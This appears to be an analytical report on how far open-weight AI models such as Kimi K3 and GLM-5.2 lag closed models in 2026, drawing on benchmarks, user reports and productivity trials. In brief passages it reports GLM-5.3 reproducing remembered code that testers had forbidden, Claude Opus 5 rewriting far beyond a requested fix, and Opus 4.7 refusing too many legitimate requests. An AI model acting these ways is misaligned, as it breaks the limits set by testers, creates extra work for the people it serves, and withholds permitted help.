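Some security companies have found almost no lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Semgrep and Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 separately in June and found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges in Graphistry's test and tied with some closed models.

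Claude Opus solved 35 when Graphistry ran it in its own harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. A difference of seven challenges out of 59 could easily be chance, and eWeek takes it as a sign that the harness can change the outcome. The Graphistry test is therefore too small and too dependent on the harness to show whether GLM-5.2 had caught up.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

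The tests that favour open-weight models may measure an easier skill. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a vulnerability from building an attack that exploits it. It concludes that AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview, whose clearest advance was in exploiting them. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If older and smaller models can do much of this work, a test of it will do little to distinguish the best models from one another.

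Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show the same pattern. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions are unclear, so a lead on it is weak evidence of greater ability.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has run longer tasks on both of Z.ai's models. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did better on short, bounded tasks than on multi-stage scenarios or open-ended research on real software. Closed models also do better on short tasks, so this result alone doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 trails them.

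Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 therefore reached this stage about eight months after the first closed model.

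The scores themselves are harder to compare because they are calculated differently. On the same benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 completed 37% of all its runs, Mythos Preview 29% and Opus 4.8 17%, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, or 23%, but a scenario counted if the model completed it even once. Its share of all runs completed may be well below 23%, and cannot be higher.

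Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. The model used its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In another test, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden this. Closed models have also relied on remembered code, so both groups' scores on security tests may be too high, and it isn't clear which group gained more.

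### Does the lag grow with task length?

Open-weight models often fall further behind in score as tasks get longer, but this can happen without any change in how far they lag in time. If a closed model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and an open-weight model 98%, and neither can recover from a mistake, they succeed on 90% and 82% of ten-step tasks, and on 37% and 13% of 100-step tasks. If an older closed model also got 98% of steps right, the open-weight model matches it at every task length, so the lag is the same for short and long tasks.

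The lag grows with task length only if open-weight models do worse on long tasks than the older closed models they match on short ones. AISI's study is the best evidence on this because it gave the same models both kinds of task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the long one, the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the network. Both models were at least two or three months further behind on the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks, which suggests that difficulty alone did not cause its longer lag on the network, though only eight of the short tasks were at the expert level.

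Still, this result covers only two models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so GLM-5.2 slipped by just one release, and AISI measured this with ten attempts on its main network. Irregular's eight-month lag points the same way, since GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind on Epoch's broader index when its weights came out. But Irregular counts from the first closed model to complete any such scenarios, and GLM-5.3 may already have been well past that model's level. Eight months is therefore probably too long, for the same reason as some of the intervals in Ihle's study.

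Outside hacking, the evidence that open-weight models trail further on long tasks is thinner and less consistent. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months comes from tasks that can last many hours, yet it is no longer than Epoch AI's average lag on general benchmarks. GLM-5.2 even led on PostTrainBench. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a benchmark that involves no sustained work, in which models reason about 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models may be behind in understanding images, just as Kimi K3 may have been behind in hacking, regardless of the length of the task.

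Open-weight models probably trail closed ones by two or three months more on long hacking tasks than on short ones, but a few contrary results would be enough to overturn that estimate. It is too early to say whether task length also increases the lag in programming and office work. METR's tasks, which range from minutes to many hours, would be well suited to settling that question if METR ran the leading open-weight models of 2026 on them.

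## What people who use the models report, and how reliable it is

Someone who uses a model every day for a month gives it hundreds of tasks that no tester wrote, and learns how much they have to check and fix its results. Experienced users who compared open-weight and closed models in 2026 mostly put the open ones several months behind, often about half a year. Their reports are better evidence of where open-weight models fall short than of how far behind they are, because these users knew which model they were judging and had often seen its benchmark scores first.

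### Closed models hold up better on unfamiliar work

Lambert's criticism of open-weight models is among the most credible because he builds them himself. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, April 2026) reports that people who use open models can tell they are less robust. The models handle long contexts less well (the context is the text a model is processing at one time), so their users have to clear it and start again more often than users of Claude or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But Lambert did not think open models were in a different class from closed ones, and he found the two far closer than many people had expected.

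In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a list of predictions in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores. He expects this to matter most when someone, such as an office worker, keeps bringing new problems to an assistant, and less in repetitive automation, where a company uses a model to do the same job thousands of times. In February he had mentioned that he still pays for the best closed models.

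Users have made similar complaints about closed models with high scores. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which did extremely well on benchmarks but which few people used as an agent. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but was not the better model to use. So dislike of open or Chinese models can't be the only reason some high-scoring models disappoint users.

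### First reactions to Kimi K3

Within days of Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz had collected dozens of user reports in *On Kimi K3*. He estimated that K3 trailed the closed frontier by at least four months and most likely six. He thought Moonshot was further behind in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than in post-training, when developers teach it to carry out tasks. He allowed for more error than usual because few people had managed to use the model yet.

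Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, thought K3 was about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, but said his own use had been fairly limited. In his view, public benchmarks are becoming less informative, but someone with really hard problems can still sense the difference between K3 and the best models. Mollick similarly wrote that people were drawing quick conclusions from saturated benchmarks and arena ratings instead of trying K3 on very hard problems.

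Several of these verdicts compare K3 with closed models whose release dates are known, so they imply a lag. The table measures that lag from the closed model's release to K3's launch, which was 11 days before the promised release of K3's weights.

| Who | Verdict on Kimi K3 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| roon, an OpenAI employee | At least on par with the best public models | None |
| Malte Ubl, using a private security benchmark | Similar to GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Just under 3 months |
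| Dean Ball | On par with the best public models of January to March 2026 at agentic coding | 3.5 to 6.5 months |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Well behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Pre-training roughly halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | About 8 months |

These figures are not five independent measurements. Mowshowitz cites an unofficial early score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that put K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and six months is also his own best guess. Greenblatt's estimate comes from testing models on mathematics without letting them write out intermediate steps, and it applies mainly to pre-training. Ball's estimate is the closest to a report of experience, but it covers only one kind of work.

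Users who gave K3 and a closed model the same task can better judge the difference between them. Echo Nolan set three models a hard design problem in machine learning. K3 proposed a complicated solution that would not work. GPT-5.6 Pro's solution was also complicated but would work, and Claude Fable 5 found a simpler one that would work too. Petr Baudis gave K3 two programming tasks that Fable had already done in a separate copy of the code. He found K3's work passable but seriously deficient by comparison, though he thought a review by GPT-5.6 Sol would make up the difference.

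Other users were much more impressed. Eleanor Berger called K3 the first open model that deserved its place in the benchmark rankings, and put it in the top three with Fable and Sol. A developer known as Theo found it far better than either at building 3D scenes in a browser, though he had tested it only a little. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, preferred K3 to Fable for designing web pages, but still chose Fable for philosophy and Sol for structured tasks. At the end of July, Willison (2026) wrote that K3 had shown open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best proprietary ones. Platformer's *China has a new top model* called K3 very good but probably overhyped.

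Users sometimes disagree even about the same kind of work. Jake Halloran found K3 close to the frontier in coding and much further behind in writing. A user called paperclippriors saw little reason to choose it for coding but found it delightful to talk to. Both may be right about their own tasks, which is a reason to distrust any single number for the whole model.

By late August, people had been using K3 for about five weeks. Cloutier and colleagues reported that it might score higher than Fable 5 on their composite of benchmarks, but that the staff at SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this to the better products Anthropic had built around its model and to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. Their article is also one of the most favourable reports on open-weight models. They wrote that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks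 that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

### When an older level of ability is enough

Some users are content with models well below the frontier. One developer who thought K3 too expensive said GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro already did what he needed. Matt Bruenig found that K3 was very good at following his instructions for researching American labour-board cases, though slower than Claude. In another developer's private test of web programming, all four models usually succeeded; K3 was the slowest and cost about half as much as Opus.

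Mowshowitz remarks that some people's real tasks, like some benchmarks, are saturated, meaning that a better model no longer gives noticeably better results. These users' reports of "no difference" are accurate for their own tasks but, like arena votes on easy prompts, are weak evidence of how models compare on harder work.

For a large share of his requests, Mowshowitz would pay ten times as much for Sol or Fable as for a model at the level of GPT-5.5. Lambert observes that many companies, by contrast, set up an open model once, find it good enough, and never replace it. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), he treats the main question about the two kinds of model as an economic one, whether users will keep paying far more for the best closed models.

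### Kimi K3.1 Pro, from launch to the new index

The first reports on Kimi K3.1 Pro show how little evidence is available on a model's release day. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) asked the model, at each of three effort levels, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing at the highest level was fairly good, except that both of the pelican's legs were on the same side of the frame. He does not claim that the test measures general ability.

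Many early users complained about how much of their usage allowance the model consumed. According to TMTPost's *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*, a Chinese business report from 29 October, one user's pelican drawing took an hour and 47 minutes and used 87% of a five-hour allowance. A developer who typed only "hello" saw the counter reach 42,000 tokens. On 26 October Moonshot apologised, restored subscribers' allowances and changed the model's settings to shorten its answers and stop it from using helper agents unnecessarily. Reports from the first weekend therefore describe a product that Moonshot changed two or three days later.

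There was also some doubt about which praise was genuine. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, mentions allegations on the social network X that paid influencers had promoted the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that until the weights came out in November, outsiders could test the model only through Moonshot's service and could not check the company's own figures.

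A change of benchmarks four days after the launch gave the sceptics some support. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in use at launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it, Astra 57 and Opus 5.5 58, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, is close to what professional users care about because it grades whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes.

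Private questions may not explain all nine of the extra points. Version 5 gives 15% of its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks done at a command line. Franzen reports that Moonshot's own results on an earlier version of that test put K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5. A gap of that size would account for nearly 4 of the 12 points on the new index. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which K3.1 Pro had almost matched Opus. The wider gap on the new index is consistent with reports from users that open-weight models were weaker than their scores implied, but the index also gives more weight to work that K3.1 Pro does poorly.

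Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so anyone who reviewed it that week had at most a few days' experience with it.

### What users notice that scores leave out

Most benchmarks record whether a model finished a task, but few record how much trouble it caused the user. Daniel Mulec reported that on almost every request, K3 got only 70% to 90% of the way to what he wanted. A pass-or-fail test would count all of those attempts as failures, while a test with partial credit would make K3 look nearly as good as Fable. Neither would measure how long Mulec spent on the rest.

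The way a model fails can matter as much as how often it fails. Suppose two models each complete 16 of 20 jobs. The first stops when it is stuck and explains the problem, so each failed job takes ten minutes to fix. The second carries on from an early mistake, so each failed job takes an hour to fix. Both score 80%, but fixing the four failures takes 40 minutes with the first model and four hours with the second. Lambert's complaint about restarts concerns how a model fails. Testers who begin every task in a fresh session will rarely see a user give up on a long session.

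Users also notice when a model does something other than what they meant. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) describes complaints about Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. People said that it rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug and made more work for reviewers than it saved. Such a program might still pass every automatic test. In April, users had complained that Opus 4.7 refused too many requests, and had filed 35 reports of unjustified refusals in Claude Code, more than in any previous month. Someone who reads only complaints about open-weight models could easily overlook how many there are about closed ones.

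Experienced users can also test models on problems that developers did not prepare for, and their results sometimes anticipate those of formal tests. Soon after K3's launch, a security researcher called s1r1us tried it on a private collection of hacking problems, including attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of them. Ubl's private benchmark, run within a few days of s1r1us's test, placed K3 level with GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models at hacking that spring. The larger joint British and American assessment of 23 July then confirmed that K3 was weak at attacks like those on V8, so s1r1us's test was the better guide to attacks on Chrome.

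### Small samples and launch-week opinions

Many reports rest on one or two tasks, far too few to rank two models. Suppose model A succeeds at 80% of tasks of a certain kind and model B at 60%. If 1,000 people each give both models one such task, about 560 of them will see no difference, because both models succeed or both fail. About 320 will see A succeed where B fails. The other 120 will see B succeed where A fails, and some of them may report online that B has overtaken A.

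Testing on ten tasks is better but still unreliable, since B would do at least as well as A in about 22% of trials even though A is much better. Social media distorts the picture further, because people are more likely to post and share surprising results than ordinary ones. A striking success shows that a model can do a task, but readers can't tell how often it succeeds unless they also see the failed attempts.

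K3 was hard to access during its launch week. Danielle Fong got an answer only after several retries, and the economist Robin Hanson always found the free version too busy. Users with urgent work had good reason to give up, so the early reports came disproportionately from enthusiasts and people with time to spare. Slow servers can also make a good model seem bad, but another company running the same weights might not have that problem.

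Even some of K3's admirers expected opinion to cool. roon declared the era of lagging Chinese laboratories over, but predicted in the same post that people would soon find K3 somewhat less useful than its scores suggested. On 28 July, Artzi (2026) noted in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the mood online strongly favoured the new models, but thought the true size of the gap would take a few more weeks to emerge. Because it came later, SemiAnalysis's August verdict deserves more weight than most of the July posts, although it too is only one company's preference.

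### Who is speaking, and what they want to be true

Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of these models has some stake in how open and closed ones compare. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, lists their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose revenue if open-weight models were as good as theirs. Academics, himself included, depend on open models for their research. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies train and run models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting models.

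Readers can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Lambert's view that closed models are more robust and OpenAI employees' praise for K3. But interests can be complicated. Viemccoy praised K3 while warning that criminals could easily turn it into a malicious coding agent, and a company that wants limits on open-weight models might benefit if people think they are powerful. Mowshowitz has no model to sell, but he believes that open-weight models are unsafe and has long argued against claims that China has caught up.

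Some commentators are also paid without telling their readers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken payment to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Most of their posts did not disclose any payment. The campaigns were about policy, not the quality of particular models, so they do not show that anyone bought reviews of Kimi, but they are a good reason to ignore praise or criticism from accounts that give no details of what they tried.

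Honest people can also misjudge a model if they know its name. Someone who believes Chinese developers train for benchmarks may take a mistake by Kimi as proof, and dismiss the same mistake by Claude as bad luck. Someone who hopes open models will win may do the reverse. We can't tell from the reports on K3 how large this effect was, because the people who wrote them knew which model they were using.

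Habit probably favours closed models. A programmer who has used Claude Code for a year has learned which instructions Claude needs and has saved them in files that go with every request. If the programmer then tries K3, it gets instructions written for Claude, in software that Anthropic may have designed around Claude's strengths. The mismatch might matter less for K3 than for other open-weight models if, as many users suspect, Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs. One tester found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten.

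### What METR learned about self-assessment

A randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools shows how badly people can misjudge their own experience. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks for METR. The programmers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

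The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a reduction of 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

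This calculation used the times that the programmers themselves reported for each task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. This is a strong reason to ask users to log each task as they finish it, rather than ask them after a month which model seemed better.

The slowdown no longer applies, because the models of 2026 are far more capable. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they feared being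 randomly assigned to do them without AI.

METR (2026) then used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates suggested that work went 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but the researcher who did the analysis considered this an upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value people were creating with AI instead of how much time it saved. The two can differ when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart that would otherwise not have been worth making. The chart adds a little value but saves no time on necessary work. O'Reilly reports that the workers put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times.

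None of this measures the difference between open-weight and closed models. A person who overrates all AI models equally will still rank them correctly, but the errors may not be equal. A fast, confident-sounding model could easily seem more productive than a slow one that makes fewer mistakes. The METR trial shows that skilled people working on their own projects can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all, so their estimate that one model is six months behind another should carry a wide margin of error.

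### How to run a better user test

METR's design would need only a few changes to compare an open-weight model with a closed one. Programmers would first write down tasks from their own work and how they would judge success. A coordinator would then give each task to both models, in separate copies of the project, using the same harness and spending limit. The programmers would receive the two results in random order, labelled only A and B. They would decide whether to accept each result and log every repair and restart. The coordinator would reveal the models' names only after recording their decisions.

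Hiding which model produced a result is difficult, because models have recognisable styles and sometimes identify themselves. The coordinator would have to remove such statements, including K3's claims to be Claude. The coordinator should also ask the programmers to guess which model produced each result. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the test was not really blind. Long interactive sessions are even harder to blind, because a user may recognise a model by its speed.

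To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, a trial like this needs about 80 tasks per model. To detect the difference between 80% and 70%, it needs about 290 per model. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks split between two conditions, was large enough for the first comparison but too small for the second. One person trying models over a weekend can't get through enough tasks for either, but a software company could collect enough in a few weeks.

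To measure the lag in months, the testers would also have to include older closed models. Otherwise, a blind trial could show that users preferred Fable to K3, but not how many months behind K3 was. If programmers accepted K3's work about as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, and less often than Opus 4.7's, K3's lag would be counted from April, when Opus 4.7 was released. The testers could also separate the quality of each model from that of the product around it by running the model a second time in the harness its developer recommends.

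Existing evidence meets only some of these conditions. Arena hides the models' names and uses people's own requests, but most requests are short and few voters have to rely on the answer. Baudis and Nolan gave competing models the same realistic tasks, but they knew which model was which and tried only one or two tasks. METR randomised its tasks in advance but compared working with AI to working without it, rather than one model to another. According to roon, many companies that buy AI for coding now build private tests from their own work. If they published the results, including the failures, outsiders would have evidence that comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

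Even a well-designed trial could lose the users who matter most, as METR's second experiment did. Programmers who depend on Claude for their hardest work may refuse to hand half of it to a weaker model, or may submit only easy tasks. The trial would then be left with the people and tasks for which the choice of model makes the least difference, so the lag would look shorter than it is. Letting both models attempt every task would reduce this problem, because nobody would have to give up their preferred model, but reviewing each task would take longer.

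## Why scores and experience diverge

Estimates of the lag for a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, span nearly the whole range. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA v2, in which a panel of AI models judges professional work. Two government institutes placed it much further behind. The table measures each lag from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched.

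| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Professional work, GDPval-AA v2 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
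| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI's tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI's long network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

The choice of tasks affects these estimates more than the choice of tester. AISI and CAISI used different hacking tests and ran the model on different servers, yet both found it level with Opus 4.6. The lag was almost three months longer on AISI's long task than on its short ones, and two months longer across all of CAISI's subjects than in hacking alone. The type of task can account for about half of the five-month spread.

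Results can differ just as much between benchmarks on the same subject. Z.ai reported a score of 74.4% on FrontierSWE, a set of software engineering projects that take from hours to dozens of hours. The Decoder notes that this was one point below Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private software engineering benchmark, Opus 4.8 led by 19 points.

### One ability or many

The more that scores reflect a single underlying ability, the less the choice of tests matters. Benchmarks largely agree with one another. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

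But these correlations include models of very different strength, and almost any test will rank GPT-5 above a small model from 2023. People who ask about the lag are comparing models of similar strength, for which the agreement should be weaker. A standard formula estimates by how much. If the correlation is *r* in the whole group, and ability varies *u* times as much in a narrower group, the correlation there is about

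r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With *r* at 0.68 and *u* at one half, r′ is 0.42. So two tests whose scores correlate well across the history of AI can still rank this summer's models differently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ after general ability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, independent of the first, that explains the most of the remaining variation.

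The first component captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to all the main benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. Models scored high on the second if they did well at computer use and simulated office work but badly at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This second component was only just larger than random data would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

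All ten of those models are closed, so the analysis does not show whether open-weight models have a profile of their own. It does suggest that developers can give equally capable models different strengths. Other studies have found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that year.

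Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the scores, and anything that raises it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve each of them.

In a deep world, an open-weight model trained hard on public coding tests would also get better at the unusual problems users bring to it. In a contingent world, it would lag wherever its developer had not invested, and users would keep running into those weaknesses. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Kimi K3 adds a little more evidence, because it was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming, two skills that Mowshowitz regards as largely the same.

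### Training on tasks that a program can check

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The problem, the tools for working on it and the checker make up a training environment.

A benchmark has nearly the same parts as a training environment, so a developer can build environments that closely resemble a public benchmark without using any of its questions. Cloutier and colleagues say that developers can easily raise their scores this way. Unlike contamination, this benchmark-directed training does not require the model to have seen any of the benchmark's answers.

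Environments also help followers catch up. According to Lambert, a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and follower labs, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test in the Intelligence Index that an environment can reproduce or imitate.

A model that has practised thousands of command-line tasks will be better at command-line work for users as well as on benchmarks. But its score misleads people who expect equal skill at work that no program can check, such as writing code that colleagues can easily maintain.

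Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, shows that open-weight models have caught up unevenly. Across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout the period. On the coding index it fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it grew moderately. One would expect this if open-weight developers had concentrated on coding, where results are easy to check automatically. But many customers also pay for coding, so a developer that ignored benchmarks might have made the same choice.

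Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones because they want to appear close behind, but he says it would be naive to attribute their success to this. Mowshowitz thinks crude training on test questions works less well than it used to, since results can now be checked against many benchmarks. A laboratory can still do better on benchmarks than in practice by concentrating on the shallow tasks that most benchmarks contain. Mowshowitz took Kimi K3's results as proof that it was a strong model and expected them to overstate its relative ability only modestly.

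### Distillation

In the simplest version of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Distillation can also help less directly, by supplying material for training on checkable tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, grade answers for another model's reinforcement learning, and produce tens of thousands of new tasks.

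Anthropic published this account on 23 February 2026, along with accusations against three Chinese developers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three had concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which it described as the skills that set Claude apart. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

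In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. On 30 September, OpenAI similarly accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

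China rejected the July accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers outside the dispute said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. After the February accusations, Fortune (2026) had asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins.

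Anthropic's evidence from February is fairly specific. The company says that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But outsiders cannot inspect its records, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. It seems likely that large-scale copying took place, but far less certain how much it improved the resulting models.

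Copied text on the scale of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could do little for pre-training but a lot for post-training, which uses much less data. Even if each exchange contained a generous 10,000 tokens, the total would be 34 billion. Cloutier and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, learned from 18 trillion tokens in pre-training, over 500 times as many. The limited benefit to pre-training fits Mowshowitz's impression that K3 was further behind at that stage. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but explains nowhere near all of its ability, and he attributes many of its gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

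The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic released it in June, and K3 was available on 16 July. A few weeks would be enough to adjust the last stage of training, but not to build a model around Fable's answers.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can shorten the real lag as well as the measured one. It makes scores misleading only if the student learns the skills that tests measure better than it learns the skills that users need. This could happen if the teacher refuses some requests, which is how The Decoder explains K3's weakness at hacking.

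A result in biology counts against this explanation. GeneBench-Pro, a test from OpenAI, measures judgement in long computational biology problems. According to Mowshowitz, Fable refused most of the test's requests, yet K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on it. If Fable's refusals caused K3's weaknesses, K3 should have been weak on this test too, unless Moonshot took its biology examples from another model.

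Another possible reason is that a student model is trained mostly on its teacher's good work. If the student makes a mistake at the twelfth step of a task, the copied examples offer little help with recovering, because a stronger teacher would rarely have been in the same position. This would matter most on long tasks, where AISI found the longer lags, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it happened with these models.

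Lambert doubts that distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress. He thinks people who focus on it overlook how much current training depends on environments, which a developer can buy or build without copying anyone.

### Data from real customers

A company that sells agents to thousands of businesses can see which jobs fail, even if it never trains on their conversations. Open-weight developers get less of this information from the same amount of use because, as AISI points out, customers can run an open-weight model privately and send no data back.

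Lambert expects this kind of knowledge to matter more as developers move on from programming to accounting, law and healthcare. Programmers have published huge amounts of code that anyone can learn from, but an accounting firm's records are private. He expects open models to struggle to keep up in these fields, though he admits there is very little evidence so far. Open-weight models did badly on Surge AI's finance and healthcare tests, which fits his prediction.

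As a reason for caution, he also noted in Interconnects that the leading American laboratories have far more computing power, purchased data and user data than their open rivals, yet have gained only fairly small margins from them. However, he was referring to margins on the Intelligence Index, which may not cover the fields where customer data helps most.

### How test settings differ from daily use

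Even a fair test can mislead users who run the model at different settings. Many models let users set an "effort" level, which mainly controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort. Mowshowitz says this typically took many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol used on similar tests.

GLM-5.2 also reasons at length. Artificial Analysis found that it used 43,000 output tokens per task, 65% more than GLM-5.1, a model of the same size that scored 11 points lower. Some of that 11-point gain may come from longer reasoning rather than better training. According to the AI vendor Morph, GLM-5.2 uses 37,000 reasoning tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 uses about 16,000.

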